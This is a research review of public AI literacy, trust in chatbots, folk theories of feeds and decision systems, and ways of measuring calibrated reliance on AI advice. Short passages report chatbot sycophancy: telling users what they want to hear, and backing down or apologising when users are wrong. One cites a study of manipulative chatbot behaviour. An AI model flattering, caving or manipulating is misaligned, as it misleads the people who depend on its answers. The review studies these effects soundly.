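Many surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge or skills instead of testing them. In a Pew survey, 37% of chatbot users said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, and another 46% said they were somewhat confident. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in a US poll that younger men were especially likely to say they had working or advanced knowledge of AI, while over half of people aged 55 or older said they had only a basic understanding.

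Self-ratings like these seem almost useless as a guide to what people know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent generative-AI use, pooled three correlations between self-rated and tested knowledge and got 0.055, which means that differences in self-rating account for about 0.3% of the differences in test scores. The evidence is thin, since all three results come from one research programme and the uncertainty range around the pooled figure includes zero. Adding a result from another study raised the pooled correlation only to 0.079.

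*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a test called AICOS, cites earlier work in which people's ratings of their own knowledge were often unrelated or only weakly related to what they knew, both about AI and about other subjects. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also describe a mismatch between self-ratings and objective measures.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, developed a test of 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI for use in higher education. Learners' scores predicted how well they did on tasks with AI support better than their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did. This is some evidence that factual knowledge goes with competent use among people in higher education, but retired people and school leavers who use the same chatbots may differ.

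A concept inventory is meant to show what people believe when they are wrong, whereas a test like GLAT gives a score. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people with no training in computing. The researchers collected common misconceptions from published research, experts and their own data, and turned them into the wrong options of multiple-choice questions. They then revised the questions with experts and non-experts. A person who picks a wrong option therefore reveals a particular misconception, much as the 45% did in the Searchlight poll. The researchers present the inventory as a first draft, so later surveys could use it, but it doesn't yet show how common each misconception is.

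Knowledge tests are also biased, because they reward guessing. Suppose two people each know three of the six answers in Pew's quiz. If one marks the other three "not sure", she scores 3, while one who guesses among the four options for each scores 3.75 on average. In that quiz, 38% of men and 23% of women answered every question correctly, but women also chose "not sure" more often on every question, so some of the gap may reflect willingness to guess.

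### Attitudes to particular uses

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked 3,513 UK residents about eight specific uses of AI rather than about AI in general. For each use, respondents said whether they had heard of it, rated how beneficial and how concerning they found it, and picked benefits and concerns from a list. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the results in *How do people feel about AI?* in 2025.

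| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Benefit chosen most often | Concern chosen most often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars | 93% | Easier travel for people who have difficulty driving (63%) | Unreliable (69%) |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | Faster identification (89%) | Police rely on it too much (57%) |
| General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT | 61% | Automates tasks (56%) | Weakens problem solving and critical thinking (66%) |
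| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 50% or less | Earlier detection (85%) | Professionals rely on it too much (64%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | Faster support (50%) | Loss of human interaction (68%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | Faster and easier care (48%) | Loss of human interaction (82%) |
| Assessing the risk that a loan goes unpaid | 24% | Faster and easier (58%) | Ignores individual differences (59%) |
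| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | Faster and easier (52%) | Professionals rely on it too much, or it ignores individual differences (60% each) |

The list includes decision-support tools, chatbots and robots but no recommender system. Among the decision-support tools, people had heard of facial recognition, the one the news covers, but mostly not of those that assess loans and benefits. Awareness had barely changed since a similar survey in 2022/23, even as public services adopted more such tools. The researchers didn't ask whether people had been through an AI loan or welfare assessment, because respondents would probably have found it difficult to say. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that respondents assessed their own awareness, so a person who vaguely remembered a headline could count as aware.

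People had opinions about uses of AI they had never heard of. Only 18% had heard of AI in welfare assessment, but 59% were concerned about it, so at least 41% of the public were concerned about something new to them. Similarly, 86% considered AI for cancer scans beneficial, though half or fewer had heard of it. These answers are reactions to a short description in a questionnaire, and experience with a real tool could change them quickly.

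Attitudes varied far more with a system's purpose than with its type. Language models and mental health chatbots both write text in reply to a person, but 63% of respondents thought language models were beneficial and only 36% thought mental health chatbots were. The researchers caution that respondents may not have known that a language model can power a mental health chatbot. Loan and welfare tools both score applicants from recorded facts, but the public on balance saw more benefit than cause for concern in the loan tool and more cause for concern than benefit in the welfare tool. Concern about the welfare tool had risen from 44% two years earlier. Although 91% saw benefits in police use of facial recognition, 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the public as a whole.

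Gustafson and colleagues found a similar contrast within medicine. More Americans supported (44%) than opposed doctors using AI to help diagnose or treat patients, but 49% opposed patients using AI for medical advice. This could mean that people distrust generative AI but accept decision support. It could equally mean that they trust doctors, who are involved only in the first case.

Some of the concerns match the systems' actual weaknesses fairly well. The most common worry about loan tools was that they ignore individual differences, as happens when the form has no field for an applicant's new job. Many respondents also expected professionals to rely too heavily on these tools. The concerns about language models match less well. The three most common were weaker thinking skills, biased content (50%) and harmful content (47%), and none of these covers false statements, which users most need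 to look out for. Respondents could only choose from a list, so the ranking partly reflects how the researchers worded the options.

In the same survey, just 8% of people thought accuracy was more important than an explanation when an AI system makes a decision, and 65% said an appeals procedure would make them more comfortable with AI. In Lee and See's terms, the public wants to base its trust more on a system's process than on its performance. This makes sense for someone who has been refused a loan, because an explanation, unlike an accuracy figure, can reveal an error in her file, though it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

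### How far people say they trust chatbots

The most detailed recent figures on trust in generative AI come from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 British adults conducted online in December 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted information from six sources on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

The share of people who trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for personal relationships. On health, just 18% trusted them "very much". Each person rated two of the six subjects, which leaves about 670 answers per subject and a margin of error of nearly four points, so the order of the top few is uncertain.

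For health information, 97% of people trusted experts at least somewhat, 82% trusted online search, 80% friends and family, 42% newspapers and television, and 19% social media. Chatbots, at two thirds, ranked in the middle, as they did on most subjects. Climate change was the only subject on which people trusted chatbots more than their friends.

The survey can't show that people trust ranking more than generation. Its search category was "Google / Other search", and a results page often begins with a paragraph that a language model wrote. Participants who rated Google highly might have been thinking of the links, that paragraph or the hospital website they usually end up on. Similarly, a low rating for social media is about the posts, and doesn't show whether people trust the recommender that selected them.

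These results also depend on who was surveyed. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used one and 35% used one every week. In the Oxford sample, about 68% were weekly users, and weekly users had between three and five times the odds of trusting chatbots on a given subject. As a crude correction, if weekly users made up 35% of the sample and the difference between them and everyone else stayed the same, the 67% for health would fall to roughly 57%.

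Trust appears lower in American polls than in Oxford's results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded in March that trust in AI "remains low", and in the 2023 survey by Gustafson and colleagues 43% trusted AI tools for information, against 72% for doctors. Country, date and what respondents were asked about may explain part of the difference. A question about "AI" can make people think of job losses and weapons, while one about a chatbot's account of how to renew a passport would not. In Pew's survey 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all US adults, said they got medical advice from chatbots, but this doesn't show that they trusted the advice, since they could have taken it to a doctor.

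### From stated trust to calibration

The 67% figure from the Oxford survey doesn't show whether people trust chatbots too much or too little, because the survey measured people's trust but not how reliable the chatbots were. The answer scale is the first obstacle to judging this, since people can mean different things by the same answer. One person who answers "somewhat" may expect eight out of ten health answers to be right, while another expects five. If the chatbot gets 80% of their questions right, only the first person's trust is calibrated.

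The other obstacle is that people ask different questions. One person wants to know how long a cold lasts and another whether two of his medicines interact. Both would be rating "health issues", though a chatbot may be much more reliable on one question than on the other. Even an accuracy figure for health questions in general would therefore not show whether either person trusts the answers they actually get to the right degree, or whether they can tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

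A survey could partly measure trust calibration by, for example, showing people ten real questions, asking how many a named chatbot would answer correctly, and then putting the same questions to the chatbot. The result would soon be out of date, because companies keep replacing their models and people go on rating "chatbots" from their memory of the old ones.

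## What interviews and diaries show about how people explain these systems

Interviews and diaries let people explain a system in their own words. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, meaning informal beliefs about how a system works that people use to make sense of what it has done and predict what it will do next. A survey can measure how many people think a chatbot looks up its answers, but it reveals little about what they do with that belief when an answer surprises them.

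### How researchers draw out a folk theory

Many people have never put their theory of a chatbot into words, so interviewers may give them a task first. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 American adults go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, then draw a diagram of where their information had gone while thinking aloud. Drawing makes people decide whether an arrow runs from the chatbot to Google or straight to the hotel, which they could leave vague in conversation. However, they may invent a theory on the spot to complete the picture.

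Diaries record explanations closer to the event than interviews do. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked people who use ChatGPT and similar products for emotional support to fill in a form within hours of each of these conversations. Over two weeks, 24 people wrote 92 entries. The researchers also interviewed every participant and collected 75 chat transcripts, so they could compare people's accounts with what the chatbot had written.

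Samples this small can show that an explanation exists and how its parts fit together. If one person in ten holds a belief, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one who does. But if 4 people out of 21 hold it, the share in the population could be from about 5% to 42%. These samples are not random, either. Volpato and colleagues started with 178 interested people and ended with 24, most of them young city dwellers in the UK. All 24 already used AI for emotional support every week, so the study excluded people who had tried it and given up.

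### Feeds as a portrait of the viewer

The early studies dealt with Facebook and Twitter. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported on 40 Facebook users, more than half of whom had not known that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they no longer saw were excluding them on purpose. In a follow-up a year later, people explained the selection largely by engagement, such as likes and comments.

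In 2017, Michael Ann DeVito and colleagues studied the #RIPTwitter protests, which began when users feared that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with a ranked one. One theory among users was that the algorithm would show people whatever the company wanted them to see. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues observe in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) that a theory this broad helps people make sense of a feed afterwards but predicts it poorly.

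TikTok users often assume that engagement, posting time and hashtags drive recommendations, according to earlier research summarised in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). They act on these assumptions to improve their own feeds or attract more viewers to their videos. Because each feed is personal, users may also connect it with their identity. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes a study in which 24 TikTok users discussed how recommendations relate to their sense of self. Popowski and colleagues cite other work in which people saw their feed as a reflection of their personality, or believed that the algorithm suppressed certain identities.

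Suppose a woman tells a friend about beekeeping over lunch and finds a beekeeping video in her feed that evening. She may conclude that the app has classed her as a future beekeeper, that her phone was listening, or that someone who sells hives paid to show her the video. If she thinks the app was listening, she will turn off its access to the microphone. But if the video appeared because she watches bread videos and other people who watch them also watch beekeeping videos, more will follow, and she may take them as proof that the app is still listening.

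Kaplan and colleagues note users' reports that TikTok's "Not interested" option fails to stop unwanted videos. The audit showed that the users were partly right, because the option helped, but often only while the test accounts kept signalling disinterest. Viewers who stop using it because they think it is useless may therefore cause the videos to return.

### People who may not know that a system assessed them

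Unlike feed users, who see a recommender's output all day, applicants usually see only a decision. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official account of this system with about 3,200 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which fell into discussions specific to these visas. According to the official account, the system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the system's analysis.

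The applicants rarely mention an algorithm. They attribute refusals to bank balances, family ties, nationality and earlier travel. One poster describes a friend who applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover, reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars and was told by letter that his finances were insufficient. The poster asks whether that sum is too little. Others in such discussions advise applicants to show that they own property, attach a letter from their employer granting leave and avoid any hint that they want to stay.

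These explanations leave out the system, but they are reasonable for refusals, because an officer made the decision and gave money as a reason. They are less useful for explaining delays. Posters compare waiting times, argue about what the official average means and ask whether a US visa speeds things up. The sorting affects waiting times because it gives routine applications a faster route, but the published documents contain little about which facts make an application routine. An applicant who waits 270 days cannot tell whether the model, a shortage of staff or her own paperwork caused the delay.

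Job seekers sometimes infer from the speed of a reply that AI was used. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), participants described what they took to be instant rejections by AI. A rejection within a minute is good evidence that nobody read the application, but weaker evidence of AI, because a fixed rule that rejects everyone without a certain licence works just as fast.

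Employers partly confirm the suspicion that software discards good applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany agreed that qualified candidates drop out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly. It is therefore reasonable for applicants who believe this to borrow wording from the job advertisement.

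Job applicants cannot see some of the causes of their rejections. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), 42 models from the assessment company pymetrics screen applicants for more than one employer, so a rejection by one firm means rejection by any other that uses the same model. An applicant with five rejections may believe that five employers independently judged her unsuitable, when a single model produced all five.

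Family members, caseworkers and specialists in the child welfare system raised a different objection in earlier interviews summarized in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024). They doubted risk models because the models focus on what is wrong with a family and ignore risks that the system itself creates. The paper also reports that models trained on risk assessment records predicted poorly, which supports the interviewees' doubts but not every reason they gave for them.

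The evidence on credit is thinner. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) draws on 29 interviews with people in India who had used instant loan apps. Towards the end, the interviewers described lending decisions that use AI and data such as call logs and location, and asked for opinions. That is a fair way to discuss a system people may never have heard of, but it doesn't show how borrowers explained being refused a loan at the time.

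### Chatbots, between a machine and a person

Wang and colleagues' drawings fell into four groups, according to the role that people gave Gemini in the hotel booking.

| Gemini's role | People | What they believed | Effect of their trust in Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key player | 4 | Gemini handles the booking and exchanges data with Google | Does not extend to Gemini |
| Medium | 4 | Gemini passes the details to Google, which arranges the booking | Extends to Gemini |
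| Representation | 4 | Gemini and Google are the same thing | Applies to Gemini directly, as does distrust |
| Agent | 9 | Gemini deals directly with the hotel service | Google plays no part in the picture |

All 21 participants saw ChatGPT as an agent that dealt directly with the travel site Expedia. They also trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini, and the researchers attribute this to their simpler picture of how it worked. Expedia's reputation and the participants' existing opinions of Google may also have contributed. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was comfortable doing so because she knew the company.

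The study concerned personal data, so trust here mostly means confidence that a credit card number is safe, which is no reason to believe a bus time Gemini gives. But a person who thinks Gemini and Google are the same thing could easily extend her trust in Google's search results to Gemini's answers. This would be an example of what Lee and See call low functional specificity.

The look of a page also affects the role people assign to a system. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?* (Liu, Ma and Yao, 2026), 345 business students saw the same headphones in ordinary search results, an AI summary or a simulated chat. With ordinary results, 48% fell into a group that mostly saw the system as a tool, and 17% into one that saw it as both an assistant and an advisor. With the simulated chat, the second group grew to 31%.

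Regular users of a chatbot often explain it as part machine and part person, as 22 of the 24 participants did in the study of emotional support. They compared the chatbot both to a friend they couldn't see and to a much larger Google. Some considered it objective because it isn't human. But half of the 24 worried that it tells people what they want to hear, and one explained that a company would lose customers if its chatbot kept contradicting them. This explanation is about the product's purpose, and it gives users good reason to discount the chatbot's praise.

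Some of the things participants did to build trust were more useful than others. Eleven checked that the content was credible, for example by asking for references or comparing it with what a doctor had told them. Seventeen learned to shape the replies through instructions and feedback, and some trusted the chatbot more as a result. But a chatbot's ability to follow instructions is poor evidence that its advice about a quarrel or a panic attack is sound. Volpato and colleagues add that the chatbot's personal, positive and persuasive language seems to make people less likely to remember that it is a machine.

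People also differ over whom to blame for a mistake. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants held the model, its designers or themselves responsible, depending on how they explained what the model did. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), about 12% of the coded responses to a chatbot's factual errors attributed the error to a human cause such as unclear input. Students were less inclined to blame themselves in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), where only 4% of 152 comments attributed made-up answers to the prompt. The students' view is safer, because a user who blames her own wording will rephrase the question, and the chatbot can easily repeat the same confident error.

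### When ChatGPT produced nonsense

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, studied how people explain an obvious failure. They asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience what they call "nonsensical hallucinations", meaning unpredictable and meaningless replies. They then interviewed the participants about what they had seen, using semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with free follow-up.

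Participants with a background in computer science or long experience of language models called the nonsense an error, while novices saw it as something the model did of its own accord. Their picture of ChatGPT also changed abruptly, from a soothing, polite entity to an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Rapp and colleagues suggest that these unsettling feelings may reveal an underlying fear of AI.

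The difference plausibly comes from how each group understands ChatGPT. A person who regards it as a program that assembles text can already explain malfunctions, so she can discard a senseless reply and carry on. A novice may have explained the earlier courteous replies by imagining a courteous character. A bizarre reply then looks like something the character chose to write, and the novice starts wondering why. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, interpret the finding in much the same way and attribute the breakdown to the lack of a mental model that can explain the strange reply.

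The sample was only 20 people, so other explanations remain possible. People who study computing may have been less afraid of AI to begin with, regardless of what they knew about language models. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and obvious nonsense is now a much smaller problem than fluent false statements. The experienced users' theory is better, but it does little to help them spot those statements. A user who has learned to recognise errors by their strangeness may accept a wrong time for the last bus, such as 21:47, because it looks plausible. Under the novices' theory, one meaningless reply can turn users against a system that answers most questions well.

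Apologies can reinforce users' idea that a chatbot is a character. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 students and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. This may be because students who notice mistakes and complain are more committed users. Chatbots also back down when users are wrong, so taking an apology as a sincere admission of error can mislead them.

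### Can a wrong theory still guide a person well?

Popowski and colleagues measured how well people can predict a feed when their theory of it is wrong. Each of 1,250 Americans saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told the rule. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People whose theory fully matched the rule averaged 97.5% correct, and people whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

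About 8% of participants did much better, scoring 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the posts the researchers used to compare rules, ranking by replies gave the same answers as ranking by likes, so a person could confuse the two without making a mistake.

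These lucky theories work because two things happen to go together, so they fail when someone uses them to change the outcome. The woman could predict the feed from the length of the posts, but shortening her own post would not have raised its score. Similarly, a visa applicant may notice that people with property get approved, but buying a flat won't help her if the officer looks at income and property merely goes along with it.

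People did well, averaging 85%, only when the rule was a single familiar idea that the algorithm applied much as they would, such as putting the newest post first. The average for all other rules was 54%. Real feeds are probably closer to these other rules, since X's ranking alone combines predictions of 15 kinds of engagement. However, the experiment left out personalisation, and a viewer who thinks "it shows me what I watch" may predict her own feed better than these figures suggest. Participants also brought their own theories to the task, and 44% believed that engagement affected the ranking when it did not.

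Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting what a system normally does is different from spotting its errors, which often requires some knowledge of how it works. This matters most for chatbots. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database will correctly expect a good answer about the capital of France, but that belief won't lead her to suspect that the chatbot made up a bus time.

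*Conversations over Clicks* (2025) describes a case in which such a mistake lasted. One author kept a journal of their work with a chatbot and, early on, gave it the credibility they would give a competent person, encouraged by phrases like "rest assured". A false belief from one reply then persisted through the rest of the journal. This is one researcher's self-observation, but it shows that people with a professional interest in chatbots can also make this error.

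People who think of a chatbot as a person can still notice real problems with it. When users complained that ChatGPT had become "lazy", OpenAI acknowledged a problem and released a fix, Business Insider reported. Laziness was the wrong explanation, since a language model cannot withhold effort, but the users were right that ChatGPT had got worse. Beliefs about a chatbot can also be partly self-fulfilling. Researchers quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it* explain that these beliefs change how people write to the chatbot, which changes its replies. A user who expects a caring companion may write warmly, receive warm replies and take them as confirmation.

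How soon users find evidence against a wrong theory depends on the kind of system. A TikTok viewer can test a theory on dozens of videos in an evening, although she sees only what the app shows her. A chatbot user tests her theory only when she checks an answer elsewhere. A visa applicant may get one result after many months, so she relies on other people's results. Das and colleagues warn that this helps applicants with common circumstances far more than those with unusual cases. They add that applicants who tailor their documents to such theories, or misrepresent their situation, can cause more checks and longer delays for later applicants.

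## How experiments measure whether trust is calibrated

Unlike surveys, experiments can record how often the system was right. Researchers choose cases whose answers they know, decide how often the AI's advice will be wrong, and record how people use it. They can calculate many different measures from these results, and the same person can look too trusting on some and not trusting enough on others.

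Suppose a man judges whether each of 100 messages is a scam. For each message, he gives his answer, sees an AI tool's answer, and can then change his own.

| His first answer | The tool's answer | Messages | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30, stays wrong in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8, switches in 12 |
| Right | Right | 30 | Changes nothing |
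| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Changes nothing |

Alone, he would be right about 50 messages. The tool is right about 70, and his final answers are right for 68.

### Accuracy, agreement and switching

Final accuracy is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments on reliance in Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review. The man's 68% is better than the 50% he would have scored alone, but worse than the 70% he would have scored by following the tool every time. Someone who behaved very differently could also score 68%. If a woman accepted right advice in only 18 of the 40 cases but resisted all 20 pieces of wrong advice, she would judge 68 messages correctly (18 + 20 + 30).

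Some researchers report an "appropriate reliance" score, the share of trials in which a person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, this score equals final accuracy, so anyone who blindly follows an accurate tool scores well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

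The agreement rate ignores correctness altogether:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all trials = 82 ÷ 100 = 82%

In 40 of those 82 cases, the man had given the same answer before he saw the tool's. If he had ignored the tool completely, his agreement rate would still have been 40%. The switch rate leaves out these coincidences:

switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ trials that began in disagreement = 42 ÷ 60 = 70%

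It still counts his 30 good switches and his 12 bad ones alike.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a woman expects a new heating system to save her €200 a year, an online calculator says €400, and she settles on €250. She has moved €50 of the €200 between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. If the true saving is €250, she relied on the calculator the right amount, and if it is €400, she relied on it too little, but the weight is 0.25 in both cases. In a yes-or-no task, each disagreement gives a weight of 0 or 1, so the man's average weight is 0.7, the same as his switch rate of 70%.

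### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept right advice after starting out wrong, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist wrong advice after starting out right:

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ trials where the person starts wrong and the AI is right = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

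RSR = refusals of wrong advice ÷ trials where the person starts right and the AI is wrong = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

Both rates leave out the 40 messages on which the man and the tool agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether he was relying on the tool or on himself. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the tool's influence, but it also removes the ten messages that both got wrong, where the tool's agreement may have made him more confident in his wrong answer.

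Neither rate means much without the other, since a person who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, people resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise it. But these people switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), so they resisted wrong advice mainly because they seldom switched at all.

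Researchers also calculate overreliance in different ways. The man's final answer matches the tool's on 22 of the 30 messages it got wrong, or 73%. Counting only those he first got right gives 12 of 20, or 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 12 errors by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20%. A reader therefore cannot compare overreliance figures from two experiments without checking what the researchers divided by. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus among their 22 experiments. Ten judged people by whether they followed right and wrong advice overall, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme that also classifies cases of initial agreement.

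### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from his general readiness to accept advice. Let H be the share of right advice he accepts (75%) and F the share of wrong advice he accepts (60%), counting only disagreements. The function Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(60%) is 0.25 and Z(75%) is 0.67. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

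d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) = 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)] = −0.46

The man's d′ measures how well he tells right advice from wrong advice. A d′ of zero would mean he can't tell them apart, and someone who accepted 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice would score about 2.6. His c is negative, which means he leans towards accepting advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnoses to judgements of news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These average rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The participants told good advice from bad about as poorly as the man with the scam tool, but they leaned heavily towards rejecting advice. Urging them to trust the AI less would therefore probably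 harm them, even though it might help him.

A shift in c is not always a fault. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, so H was the share of real themes that people recognised. AI recommendations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people who received them needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias". However, people without AI help were very reluctant to say yes, so the lower threshold may have been closer to a sensible balance. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

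d′ is unreliable in small samples. If the man had switched on 42 of the 60 disagreements at random, he would have had almost a one in five chance of accepting correct advice at least 30 times, so his modest discrimination could be luck. Many experiments give each person only 15 or 20 cases, and anyone who accepts all the correct advice gets an infinite d′ unless the researchers adjust the formula.

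### A benchmark for what the person could have achieved

The man accepted wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times, which suggests that he relies on the tool too much. Yet he would have done better by following it every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute such contradictions to judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. They instead compare the person's score with what an ideal decision maker could achieve by choosing between the person's own answer and the tool's.

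The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is 70, the better of always following the tool and never following it.
- The benchmark is 90 if an ideal chooser can always tell who is right, since both answers are wrong for the other ten messages.
- The best score at the man's own level of reliance is 88. He follows the tool in 42 of the 60 disagreements, so an ideal chooser with the same quota would accept all 40 pieces of right advice and two pieces of wrong advice.
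- The man's actual score is 68.

Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (90 − 88) ÷ (90 − 70) = 10%

discrimination loss = (88 − 68) ÷ (90 − 70) = 100%

By this measure, the man follows the tool about as often as he should, but on the wrong messages. Telling him the tool's overall accuracy would barely help, because he needs clues to which of its answers are wrong.

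That conclusion depends on the benchmark of 90, which assumes that such clues exist. If nothing in the messages or the tool's answers distinguishes its mistakes, the best policy is to follow it every time and score 70. The man follows it in only 70% of disagreements, so he would then be relying on it too little. The formulas would also stop working, because the benchmark would equal the baseline and the possible gain would be zero. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the benchmark. The upper limit assumes that every case is fully knowable. The lower limit is the score an ideal chooser could get by knowing only which group of similar cases each case belongs to.

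The researchers who ran an experiment on law school admission questions suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it reduced their performance far more. The framework used in the reanalysis can also weight errors by how serious they are, whereas a percentage of correct answers counts paying a scammer and holding back a genuine payment as equally bad.

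### What people report and what they do

The best-known trust questionnaire dates from 2000, when Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a list of 12 statements about an automated system. People rate each from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Researchers often combine them into one score:

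trust score = [sum of the seven trust ratings + sum of (8 − rating) for the five distrust statements] ÷ 12

As with the survey answers about trust, a score of 5 on the questionnaire does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so the questionnaire is more useful for comparing groups. If one group uses a tool that is right 90% of the time and another uses one that is right 60% of the time, the first group should score higher.

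Researchers can avoid the problem of scale by asking for a percentage:

calibration gap = average confidence in the AI's answers − the AI's accuracy

If the man expects the tool to be right 70% of the time, the gap between his expectation and its actual accuracy is zero, even though he accepted most of the wrong advice that he could have resisted. Asking for his confidence in each answer reveals more. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If he says 70% every time, he scores 0.21. If he says 90% for every right answer and 30% for every wrong one, he scores 0.03. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor result does not show which is lacking.

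Reported trust predicts behaviour only weakly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) studied 298 people and found that questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both agreement with the AI and the switch rate. Reported trust therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in each measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.425, between people's stated reliance on a system and how often they followed it, which accounts for 18% of the variation. The gap between what people report and what they do is probably partly noise, since 15 decisions measure a person's behaviour only roughly, but some of it is likely to be real, because reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves.

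Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations and concluded that when people report less trust in AI, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. The evidence is thin, because only one of the studies exposed people to AI errors and then measured reliance, which fell less than the trust ratings did. In another, describing a situation as risky affected what people said about the AI more than whether they followed its advice.

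Unchanged behaviour can be reasonable, too. Suppose a user's estimate of a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% after she sees it make a mistake. If she expects to be right only half the time on her own, she should still follow the tool when she has no other information. To call her reliance excessive, researchers would need to know how well she would have done without the tool, which neither a trust score nor a switch rate measures.

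### Does answering first change the answer?

Switch rates, RAIR and RSR all require a two-step design, in which people answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this design. In a one-step design, people see the advice together with the question. This is closer to how most people use a chatbot, but researchers cannot tell whether someone who gave the tool's answer would have given it without the advice.

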